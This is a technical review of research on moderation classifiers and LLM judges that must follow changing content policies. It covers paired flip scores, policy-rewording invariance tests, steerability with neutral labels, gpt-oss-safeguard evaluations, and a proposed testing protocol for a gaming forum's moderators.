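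It's odd that the second stage could make the model so much worse. It is a single pass over 3,816 examples at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate, and the examples are balanced and correctly labelled as far as anyone knows. Song and colleagues conclude that more data alone isn't enough, but they don't explain why it made the model worse. Without an explanation, it is hard to say whether the pairwise loss teaches the model to read policies or mainly stabilises a training run that would otherwise go wrong.

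In the first stage, randomising the policies also had mixed effects, raising the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowering its flip score on held-out policies by 9.7. Without randomisation, the flip score after that stage would have been 67.2, only about 3 points below the finished model's 70.4. Most of the flip-score gain from the rest of the training therefore made up for the loss from randomisation.

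Some of these swings may be noise. The team got almost identical results when it ran its finished models several times on the same test, but those runs don't measure how much retraining with a different random seed would change the scores. The held-out half of the benchmark also contains only 152 images.

None of the ablations removes only the matched pairs. Dropping the pairwise loss leaves the pairs in the data. The first stage also contains label flips, because the team favoured images whose label changes with the policy, and its 3,000 examples come from only 1,703 images. A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same policies, loss and number of examples, one on images that each appear under a single policy and the other on matched pairs. The jump from 4.8 to 70 in the first stage suggests that policy-dependent examples are very effective even with an ordinary loss, but the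 baseline model had no moderation training.

The team also tried having the model write out its reasoning before answering, which lowered average F1 at both sizes and in both stages.

### The drop on held-out policies

The 7B model's F1 falls from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on held-out ones, and the 3B model's falls from 85.6 to 47.8. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 66.7 on either set of policies, but the 7B model is more accurate on the held-out ones, at 70% compared with 50% for flagging everything.

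One held-out policy accounts for about half of the 7B model's fall. It belongs to an identity-verification service that wants to receive only identity documents and bank cards, so it blocks every image that doesn't contain one, including selfies, landscapes and pictures of food. The project's four other privacy policies block identity documents instead. On the privacy prompts in the held-out half, PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% right, the 3B version got 10.7% and Gemini got 92.0%.

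The correct label for nearly all of these 150 prompts must be "prohibited", because the smallest Qwen model in the comparison hardly ever flags anything and got only 1.3% of them right. Leaving them out would raise F1 on held-out policies to about 76 for the 7B model but only to about 56 for the 3B model, so the 3B model's errors are not limited to these prompts.

These prompts also explain why Gemini has a higher F1 and accuracy than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on held-out policies but a much lower flip score. A pair needs one prompt of each label, so if nearly every privacy prompt is labelled "prohibited", they form hardly any pairs. The flip score therefore leaves out the policy on which PolicyShiftGuard does worst. On the other held-out policies, PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy is about 80%, compared with about 76% for Gemini.

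The other held-out policies are much less surprising. The 14 auxiliary policies cover the same seven risk categories, and several differ from a held-out policy by a single item:

| Held-out policy | What it blocks | Auxiliary policy | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pharmacy | Hard drugs, acts of consumption | Anti-addiction education | The same, plus cannabis |
| Anti-spam community | Hate speech, profanity, scams, sexual adverts, links | Political news | The same, minus links |
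| Brand manufacturer | Counterfeits, logos, design sketches | Celebrity news | The same, minus design sketches |
| Hindu | Beef, taboo acts, offensive gestures | Southeast Asian Buddhist | The same, with alcohol in place of beef |

The wording of these policies differs, and the model still has to detect the one item that changed. But these closely related policies may have contributed as much as the pairwise loss to the second stage's improvement on held-out policies. The second stage introduced both, and the drop in performance without the pairwise loss can't show how much each contributed, because the model may have needed that loss to benefit from the new policies.

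PolicyShiftGuard's pattern of errors suggests that it learned to check an image against a list of things to block, and to update that list from the policy. This is more useful than a fixed taxonomy, but it doesn't extend to a policy that lists what to allow and blocks everything else, even though such a policy is easy to state and Gemini can apply it.

### Pairs that change the image instead

A few months earlier, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a paper at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, tried a different kind of pair. Its model, SafeGuard-VL, is also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

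The full version of SafeGuard-VL has two training stages. The first teaches the model to describe harmful images, without using labels. Qwen2.5-VL writes a caption for each of about 100,000 images, but it tends to leave out the harmful details because of its safety training. Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, adds those details, and Qwen2.5-VL trains on the corrected captions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the correct label under the policy in the prompt. The examples come from LlavaGuard, whose policies differ mainly in which categories they exempt.

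Training made the model better at detecting harmful images. On UnsafeBench, a benchmark with 9 categories of harm and a single policy, the average score rose from 41.7 for the base model to 67.0 after captioning and 72.2 after both stages.

The paper's second benchmark, SafeEditBench, tests adaptation to different policies. It consists of 62 unsafe images and an edited copy of each, in which an image generator has removed the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five Gemini-generated policies that the model hadn't seen in training. The version of SafeGuard-VL trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6, lower than its base model's 48.7. With edited images added to the training data, it scored 49.4, less than a point above the base model. The paper gives no SafeEditBench score for the full two-stage model.

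A matched pair keeps the image fixed and changes the policy, so the model has to get the answer from the policy. An edited pair keeps the policy fixed and changes the image, which teaches the model to look closely but doesn't require it to read the policy. If the policy prohibits weapons, a model can get both images right just by having learned that weapons are bad and cameras are fine.

Song and colleagues later tested the reinforcement-learning version of SafeGuard-VL on their own benchmark, PolicyShiftBench. Its average F1 was 51.0, compared with 20.6 for the base model, but its flip score was 4.0, slightly below the base model's 4.8. So the training made the model flag far more of the prohibited images without making it more responsive to the policy. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SafeGuard-VL, because Song and colleagues are a rival team, put seven policies in every prompt, and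 didn't test the full version or the one trained on edited images.

The reverse comparison, on SafeEditBench, is more informative about PolicyShiftGuard because the benchmark's policies come from outside the project. The 7B version scored 61.7 and the 3B version 55.1, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This suggests that PolicyShiftGuard's training also helps with policies written in a different style from its own. The team tested only the finished models, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the second stage.

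### What might not carry over to text

The labelling method relies on facts that most observers would agree on. It is usually clear whether an image shows a tattoo, but whether a post is an insult depends on what the policy means by "insult", and often on who is speaking to whom. Zhang and colleagues found that intent is even harder to judge. A developer working with text could record simple facts, such as whether a post contains a link or names a protected group, but rules built only from these would omit much of what real content policies cover.

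Photographs also tend to contain many unrelated details. A picture of a family dinner might show faces, wine, a tattoo and a brand logo, which would put it close to the boundary of policies in four categories. A one-line post on the gaming forum has fewer details, so the forum's developer would probably have to write a policy edit for each post, such as deleting the single-player exception for the unlimited ammunition tip, instead of drawing from a shared set of policies.

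The size of the improvement might also differ for text. Some of the base model's errors on images must come from missing a small licence plate or a blurred logo, and training could have fixed those without making the model better at reading policies. A text classifier receives the words directly, so it may gain less from this kind of training, or the task may be easier for it from the start.

The policies are also simpler than most written for people. Each is in English and states its context and principle, then lists what it blocks and what it allows. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test policies written like legal documents or long policies written by users. In Meta's 26,000 words of policy, an exception may be many pages away from the rule it modifies, and this experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained on short lists would find it. The model card, *PolicyShiftGuard-7B*,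 recommends the model only for research.

The pairwise loss, however, does not depend on images. It needs only the model's score for the answer "unsafe" under two policies, which any guard model that outputs a label can provide. Hoover and colleagues could train DynaGuard with the same loss if they made matched pairs by deleting the violated rules from their synthetic policies.

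## How can one test whether a model is reading the policy?

A test has to catch two errors, keeping the same verdict when the policy's meaning changes and changing the verdict when only the wording changes. The paired flip score detects only the first error, and accuracy under a single policy detects neither.

Suppose the gaming forum tests four classifiers on 100 posts, 20 of which explain cheats for single-player games. Each classifier gets 95 posts right under the current policy, including those 20. The moderators then resubmit the 20 posts in three ways: with the single-player exception deleted, which should change all 20 verdicts; with the policy reworded, which should change none; and with exactly the same prompt as before.

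| Classifier | Accuracy, current policy | Changed after deletion | Changed after rewording | Changed on identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 95% | 18 | 3 | 3 |

A follows the policy, B ignores the exception, and C reacts to any edit. The rewording probably had no effect on D. D changed a few verdicts after it, but the last column shows that D changed just as many when nothing was edited.

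Real models vary like this, even at settings meant to make their output repeatable. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models grade texts from 1 to 5, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent". On a set of summaries, 81% of Gemma-4-31B's grades and 82% of GPT-5.4's kept their meaning after the reversal. When the models graded the summaries twice on the original scale, Gemma repeated 98% of its grades and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two looked equally reliable on the reversal test alone.

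### Rewording the policy

Weng and colleagues tested for both errors. They gave each language model a record of what an AI agent had done and a policy prohibiting six actions, such as facilitating fraud or sharing a user's data without authorisation. Another model then rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning: changing the syntax ("must not share" became "must not be shared"), replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front.

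Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify what, the default verdict in unclear cases, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three found all six preserved. About 97% passed the first time, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

To correct for random variation, the team ran the original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed. The excess flip rate is

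excess flips = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share that differ between identical runs.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows the share of verdicts that changed when the team replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Excess: syntax | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions moved | Excess: all three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
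| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". DeepSeek changed 20 times as many verdicts for the lenient policy as it did, on average, for an equivalent rewrite, and even Gemini changed almost five times as many. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the comparison, showed no excess flips.

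Still, the smaller judges are sensitive to where exceptions appear. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the judges. This matters for content moderation, where people routinely reorganise policies without meaning to change them. In one case, where an agent had republished public-health text on a blog, DeepSeek labelled the action safe three times under the original policy and again after a change of syntax, but unsafe when the exceptions came first. Its stated reason was that the agent had not verified its authorisation, which was the subject of the relocated exception.

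Some of the rewrites may have changed the policy's meaning. In the paper's example of a synonym edit, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A company's unreleased accounts are confidential without being private in the usual sense, and a manager can authorise a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. Three annotators agreed that such edits preserve the policy, but a judge that treats the two versions differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

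The correction for random variation may also be too strong. The team uses the majority verdict from the three identical runs as the reference for each item. A new run will disagree with a majority less often than with another single run, so if the team compared rewrites with that majority, subtracting the full disagreement rate between runs removes too much. This could help explain the negative figures, and it would make the least repeatable judges look better than they are.

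The results also depend on the policy. When the team repeated the experiment with a different base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges to the most (6.1%), and Claude Haiku had the fewest (0.5%).

### From strict to lenient

The strict and lenient policies covered the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and told it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe".

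This shows that the judges used the policy text, but they could have produced the same pattern by following the one sentence about doubtful cases and ignoring the six rules. The test also doesn't check whether the right verdicts changed. A judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would get a perfect score for direction.

People had already labelled each test item under a strict and a lenient standard, which allows a rough check. Their two labels differed on about a quarter of the items. Claude Haiku changed its verdict on 34% of those, but also on 31% of the items where people's labels stayed the same. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 70% and 59%. The human annotators worked from different texts, and Weng and colleagues' two policies may differ more than those texts do, so some of the additional changes could be correct. But the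 judges' changes seem to reflect a general shift toward leniency more than a reassessment of particular items.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their measurements into a single number between 0 and 1:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)).

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of "unreasonable" flips, meaning flips under an equivalent rewrite on an item whose strict and lenient human labels agree.

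| Judge | U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

Gemini's figure is a range because many of its answers were malformed. The lower end counts each malformed answer to an equivalent rewrite as a flip.

The score mostly reflects U, the share of verdict flips that count as "unreasonable", which is a poor measure. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and DeepSeek, U accounts for almost 90% of the points lost, and for GPT-5.6-sol it accounts for all of them. Because U is a share, it doesn't depend on how many flips there are, and the team doesn't correct it for random variation. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdicts no more often after equivalent rewrites than on identical reruns, so its "unreasonable" flips were probably noise, yet it loses almost half of its score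 for them.

U also depends on the mix of items. The team used three equivalent rewrites of the policy and two that shift its emphasis. If a judge's flips were pure noise, spread evenly over all five rewrites and all items, three fifths would fall under the equivalent rewrites. People's labels agreed on half of the items used to calculate U for GPT-5.4-mini, so such a judge would have a U of 30% and a score of 0.55 on those items. They agreed on two thirds of the items used for Claude and DeepSeek, where the same judge would have a U of 40% and a score of 0.40. GPT-5.4-mini's lead is therefore partly due to its sample. With the second base policy, where all four of the smaller judges received the same items, DeepSeek was slightly ahead (0.66 against 0.64). The separate measurements are more useful than the combined score, and the team recommends publishing them alongside it.

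### Policies that contradict ordinary norms

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on policies that depart further from what models learn in safety training than a lenient safety policy does. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised guard models. They measured what they call steerability, the share of items on which a judge changes its verdict when the policy changes.

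Their base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It prohibits harmful content in these categories but allows neutral information. They then wrote two variants:

- **Policy a** allows any mention of self-harm and prohibits any mention of sexual content.
- **Policy b** prohibits any mention of any of the five categories, so that even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" becomes unsafe.

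People had recorded each item's category and severity, so the team could work out the correct labels under every policy. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the two variants should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe items, which would be 50% for guessing) fell from 67% under the base policy to 58% under policy a and 54% under policy b.

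Removing the policy changed accuracy under the base policy by about 2 points at most, evidently because the judges had already learned roughly what it contained. By contrast, in *LPG*'s tests on business rules, removing the policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points and left all three models with an F1 below 6%. Models cannot infer rules such as a company's requirement that every conversation include a survey link. An ordinary safety policy is therefore a poor test of whether a model is reading it, because the model can do well from memory.

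Steerability also has a weakness, because it counts changed verdicts rather than correct ones. Suppose a judge wrongly labels the question about self-harm resources unsafe under the base policy. "Unsafe" is correct under policy b, so the judge should keep its verdict, but doing so lowers its steerability even if it read policy b perfectly. This may have happened often, since the allowed requests in this dataset are designed to resemble prohibited ones.

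### Do the words "safe" and "unsafe" cause the problem?

Alloula and colleagues suspected that the label names trigger a safety prior. They describe judging as two steps, in which the model first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, then maps this to a label. The prior affects the second step when the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", but a label such as "1" is not already associated with safety.

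Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a message about self-harm is "unsafe", and that reading a policy which allows the message shifts the odds by a factor of 20 towards "safe". The odds are then 99 to 20, so the model still gives "unsafe" a probability of 83%. If the labels are instead 1 and 2 and the model starts with even odds, the same shift gives the correct label a probability of 95%.

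To test this, the team asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2, defined exactly as before but without any mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled on the multilingual requests. The effect on balanced accuracy (in percent) was much less consistent:

| Test set | Policy a, safe/unsafe | Policy a, 1/2 | Policy b, safe/unsafe | Policy b, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
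| Multilingual, with replies | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Recent slang and events, requests | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Recent slang and events, with replies | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Sorry-Bench is a public benchmark with its own categories, so its two policies differ from the others. Neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by less than 4 points. In one comparison, they lowered it by 19 points, to the level of guessing. Accuracy rose by about 1 point on average, so many of the additional flips must have been wrong.

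The experiment also changed more than the labels. The neutral prompt removed any mention of safety and severity, and specified what belongs in categories 1 and 2 for each topic. Clearer instructions could explain part of the gain.

Another of the team's experiments is evidence against the idea that the words "safe" and "unsafe" alone cause the errors. It kept those labels but used a policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Most also followed the policy on the multilingual requests, labelling truly harmful ones as safe because they had nothing to do with sport. The exceptions included the Claude models, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya and the specialised guard model Nemotron, which each got more than 15% of these wrong, as one would expect from a strong safety prior. But most judges could set their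 safety prior aside when the policy looked nothing like a safety policy. They may do worse on policies a and b because these resemble ordinary safety policies so closely that a model overlooks the differences.

### Is moving a threshold easier than reversing a norm?

Weng and colleagues' judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts in the strict-to-lenient test, while Alloula and colleagues' judges changed about 5% in the steerability study. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different baselines. The judges in the strict-to-lenient test made between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many changes as the human labels would suggest, and those in the steerability study made about a third of the changes they should have made. The two studies also used different models, languages and material.

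One possible explanation is that models can easily apply a stricter or looser standard but have trouble allowing content they would otherwise classify as harmful. The evidence for this is mixed. Policy b only moves a threshold, since it bans neutral information along with harmful content, yet the judges did at least as badly on it as on policy a. One of the Sorry-Bench policies reverses a strong norm by allowing help with crimes, but balanced accuracy under it was only 5 points lower than under the benchmark's ordinary policy.

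Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested reversals more directly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using criteria for grading medical answers. When they reversed a criterion, the small model Qwen2.5-7B reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. But when they kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one, the model still reversed its verdict in only 38% of cases. Because it often missed the difference between good and bad answers, its results don't show much about how it handles reversed criteria in particular.

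The instruction about doubtful cases may matter more than the difference between thresholds and norms. Weng and colleagues' policies state which way to lean in such cases, whereas policies a and b require the model to notice a change within particular categories. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of edit on the same models and items.

### A test protocol

A developer or customer can run such a comparison without access to a model's weights. For the gaming forum, it might look like this:

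1. **Collect items near a boundary.** The moderators choose and annotate posts as they would for training. By Weng and colleagues' calculation, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 185 items if identical runs disagree 5% of the time. A 3-point effect takes about 480.

2. **Repeat the identical prompt.** Three runs per item give a usable estimate of random variation. Weng and colleagues recommend six for anyone who wants to examine individual items.

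3. **Remove the policy.** If the classifier does equally well without it, the test policy is too ordinary to show whether the model reads. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing judges that work from written criteria, includes a similar check. The moderators can also remove the post and keep the policy, since Bagaria and colleagues could partly predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone.

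4. **Delete clauses.** The moderators delete the rules that a post breaks or the exception that protects it. As a control, they also delete rules that don't affect the post.

5. **Reverse rules.** One version of the policy allows insults, and another prohibits friendly greetings. A model with a safety prior should do worse on the first than on the second. If it fails on both, a rule about something neutral, such as ball sports, shows whether it can follow an unusual policy at all. The moderators should use similar numbers of deletions, reversals and changes in strictness, so that they can compare the results.

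6. **Reword the policy.** This includes paraphrasing, reordering the rules as in *LPG*'s shuffling probe, and moving the exceptions. It should also include adding a version number or review date, which in Weng and colleagues' test changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, before any correction for random variation. At least two people should check that each rewrite preserves the meaning.

7. **Change the label names.** The moderators replace "allowed" and "prohibited" with 1 and 2 and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Then they swap the numbers, because numbers aren't neutral either. Kim and colleagues found that reversing a scale reduced agreement by more than repeated runs did in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Those were quality ratings, so the effect on a two-way label could be smaller.

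8. **Score in pairs.** The moderators calculate a paired flip score as well as F1. In Song and colleagues' tests, the guard model GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an average F1 of 59 but a paired score of 3.

To test for both errors at once, the moderators can add an equivalent rewrite of each policy, so that every post has four prompts, and give credit only when all four verdicts are correct. A classifier that ignores the policy scores zero, as does one that changes its verdict after every edit. One that answers at random scores about 6%. An otherwise perfect classifier that errs at random on 5% of prompts gets all four right only 81% of the time, so the moderators should compare the result with how often the classifier gets the same prompt right four times out of four.

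## Could reasoning, or one classifier per policy, do the job instead?

Training on perturbed and synthetic policies is one way to keep a classifier from repeating learned judgments instead of following the policy it is given. A developer could instead use a model that reasons through the policy in writing before it answers, or train a small classifier for each policy, so that no classifier has to read a policy at all.

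### What OpenAI has disclosed

A prominent reasoning model of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly their parameter counts in billions). Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open-weight models. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, and the customer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

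gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI began building that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgements. But neither the launch post nor OpenAI's report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), specifies which policies the models trained on, whether any were perturbed or synthetic, or whether the same content appeared under conflicting policies.

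This matters because a model could earn the full reward by memorising the policies if they never varied. For example, reinforcement learning did not make SafeGuard-VL more responsive to policy changes. OpenAI often changes its policies, typically launching a product with strict ones and adjusting them later. Its records may therefore contain many natural label flips, but it doesn't say whether it trained on them.

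### What does an accuracy of 46% mean?

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several of its internal policies at once. It counted an answer as correct only if the model labeled the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
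| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These figures look poor mainly because the measure is strict. If a model is right under each policy with probability a, and its errors are independent, it is right under all k policies with probability a^k. OpenAI doesn't give k. If k were 10, a score of 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy per policy, and the base model's 32.5% to 89.4%. If k were 5, the accuracies per policy would be 85.7% and 79.9%. Real errors probably cluster on difficult texts, which would make accuracy per policy lower than these estimates.

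The 14-point gain over the base model shows that OpenAI's training helped with OpenAI's policies. It can't show that the skill transfers to other policies, because the model may have trained on the test policies. The 3-point lead over gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI calls surprising given how small its new models are, can't show this either. gpt-5-thinking also had some familiarity with the policies, since OpenAI teaches its safety policies to its main reasoning models too. The score a model would get without seeing the policies is also unknown. A model that always answered "allowed" would be right about every text that breaks none of the policies.

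On two public datasets of ordinary harms, the gains over the base model were smaller. The 120b model's F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set was 82.9, compared with 80.4 for its base model. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the scores were 79.3 and 76.7. OpenAI claims that reasoning helps its models generalise to newly written policies, but it published no comparison with a version that doesn't reason.

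### An outside test

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on policies from outside OpenAI. They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third rewrites the policy using invented concepts that its text defines. A model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven. The table gives the percentage of fully correct lists.

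| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

This measure is as strict as OpenAI's, and models also lose credit for mistakes in the answer key, which is a majority vote of three language models. If 2% of the key's labels were wrong, even a perfect model would match the whole key only 72% of the time with 16 rules and 51% with 33. But strictness doesn't explain the drop from 38.6% to 2.0%. A less strict measure of error is the share of listed rules that appear in only the model's list or only the key. By that measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's error rose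 from 18% to 52% when exceptions and conditions were added, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 10% to 15%.

In the one-rule-at-a-time tests, the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the clauses relevant to each rule, and with that help it handled exceptions well. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be finding and combining the relevant parts of a long policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, supports this. It says that the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens works best, and that adding further policies to the prompt lowers accuracy slightly. A customer could check a long policy one rule at a time, but 29 rules would then need 29 calls per conversation.

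### Does the reasoning itself help?

Gpt-oss-safeguard differs from other guard models in its size and training data as well as its reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a standard safety dataset, once with labels alone and once with reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They trained another version on one-sentence summaries of that reasoning.

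| Test | Labels alone | One sentence | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety benchmarks (F1) | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| DynaGuardrail (F1) | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| CoSA (F1) | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.882 |
| Average time per item | 0.019 s | 0.026 s | 0.051 s |

DynaGuardrail, which is unrelated to DynaGuard, covers unsafe conversations, financial advice, tax advice and attempts to hijack a chatbot. CoSA's policies can contradict ordinary safety norms, for instance by permitting slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in film work. Reasoning made little difference except on CoSA, where it added 6 points. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model did no better on CoSA than the original Llama (0.822), so training on a standard taxonomy evidently did not help it follow unusual policies.

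Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that reasoning gave no benefit under a fixed taxonomy. A small Llama model scored 81.35 when trained to reason and 81.42 when trained only on labels, and Na estimates that reasoning requires about 100 times as much computation as a small classifier. He predicts that reasoning will help with compositional rules, but he didn't test this. The *SafePyramid* results support his prediction. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high barely changed its score on separate rules. But on a measure that tolerates a few errors, it added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts.

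Reasoning may help most when a policy differs from those in training. DynaGuard's results are consistent with this. Reasoning improved its score on an ordinary safety benchmark but not on business rules, and the version tested had trained only on business rules, so ordinary harms were the unfamiliar task. PolicyShiftGuard fits this explanation less well because it did worse with written reasoning, although reasoning about a policy wouldn't fix mistakes in recognizing what an image shows.

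However, better scores don't prove that a model reaches its verdict by reasoning. When Na had a guard model rewrite its reasoning from scratch, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Measurements of the model's internal state also suggested that the verdict was set before the reasoning was finished. That model had learned a fixed taxonomy, so it may have needed little reasoning. But OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is given a policy to follow, can also include content that doesn't reflect that policy. Moderators can use the reasoning to find unclear passages in their policy, but they can't assume that it explains the verdict.

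The deletion probe in *LPG* is better evidence that reasoning improves policy-following, although it comes from one small model. By the earlier estimate, Qwen3-4B got both sides right about four times as often with reasoning as without it, and it had not been trained on perturbed policies.

Varied training data can still help. Sreedhar and colleagues added conversations in which the instructions specify what a chatbot may and may not discuss. On CoSA, this raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.909 with full reasoning and from 0.837 to 0.867 with one sentence of reasoning. (The 0.862 appears to come from a version trained on 5,000 examples, which would explain why it differs from the table.) The one-sentence model with the extra data did about as well as the full-reasoning model without it, with roughly half the delay. To separate the effects of varied data and reasoning, someone would need to train four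 copies of one model, one for each combination of with or without perturbed policies and with or without reasoning, and compare their paired flip scores.

### Reasoning only when necessary

Some developers try to keep the benefits of reasoning without using it on every post. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to work with or without reasoning. On the two custom-policy tests, it averaged 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without, and they suggest turning reasoning on when the policy is new or has changed. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard to identify which policies in the prompt need written reasoning. SingGuard stops reasoning early once its confidence passes a fixed threshold.

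*Jev-Guard* (2026) instead reduces how much policy text the model reads. It arranges policies in a tree, finds the branch that applies, and classifies the content under that branch's policy alone. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average, and the classification reached 93.7% accuracy on the developers' own test cases. This could help with gpt-oss-safeguard's problem with long policies, if the model picks the right branch. The model would miss any exception stored in another branch.

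### One classifier for one policy

A classifier that applies only one policy can learn to label content without reading the policy, because the policy never varies. The same shortcut ruins a classifier that has to follow whichever policy it is given. But training a single-policy classifier requires labelled examples, which a new policy doesn't have.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generate them from a description of the policy and a few unlabelled samples of the kind of text to be judged. Their method works as follows:

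1. **List what can vary.** A language model lists "dimensions" that could affect the label. For a rule against disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees, one dimension might be whose location it is.
2. **List the possible values.** For each dimension, the model proposes a range of cases, such as coordinates that belong to a landmark and not to a person. Asking it to include less likely cases keeps the examples from all looking alike.
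3. **Write an example.** A program picks a dimension, a case and a target label at random. The model then writes a difficult example that should have that label, and explains why.
4. **Hold a debate.** An "advocate" always defends the target label. Two judges, one inclined to find violations and the other strict about the wording, assess the example separately. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and vote again.
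5. **Accept or rewrite.** If both judges accept the target label in either round, the example goes into the training set. Otherwise, the model rewrites it in response to their objections and the debate starts again. After a set number of failures, the program discards the example.

In one case, the target label was "allowed", but the model wrote a dialogue in which a chatbot gave out the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label twice. In the rewritten version, the chatbot refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of service centres instead.

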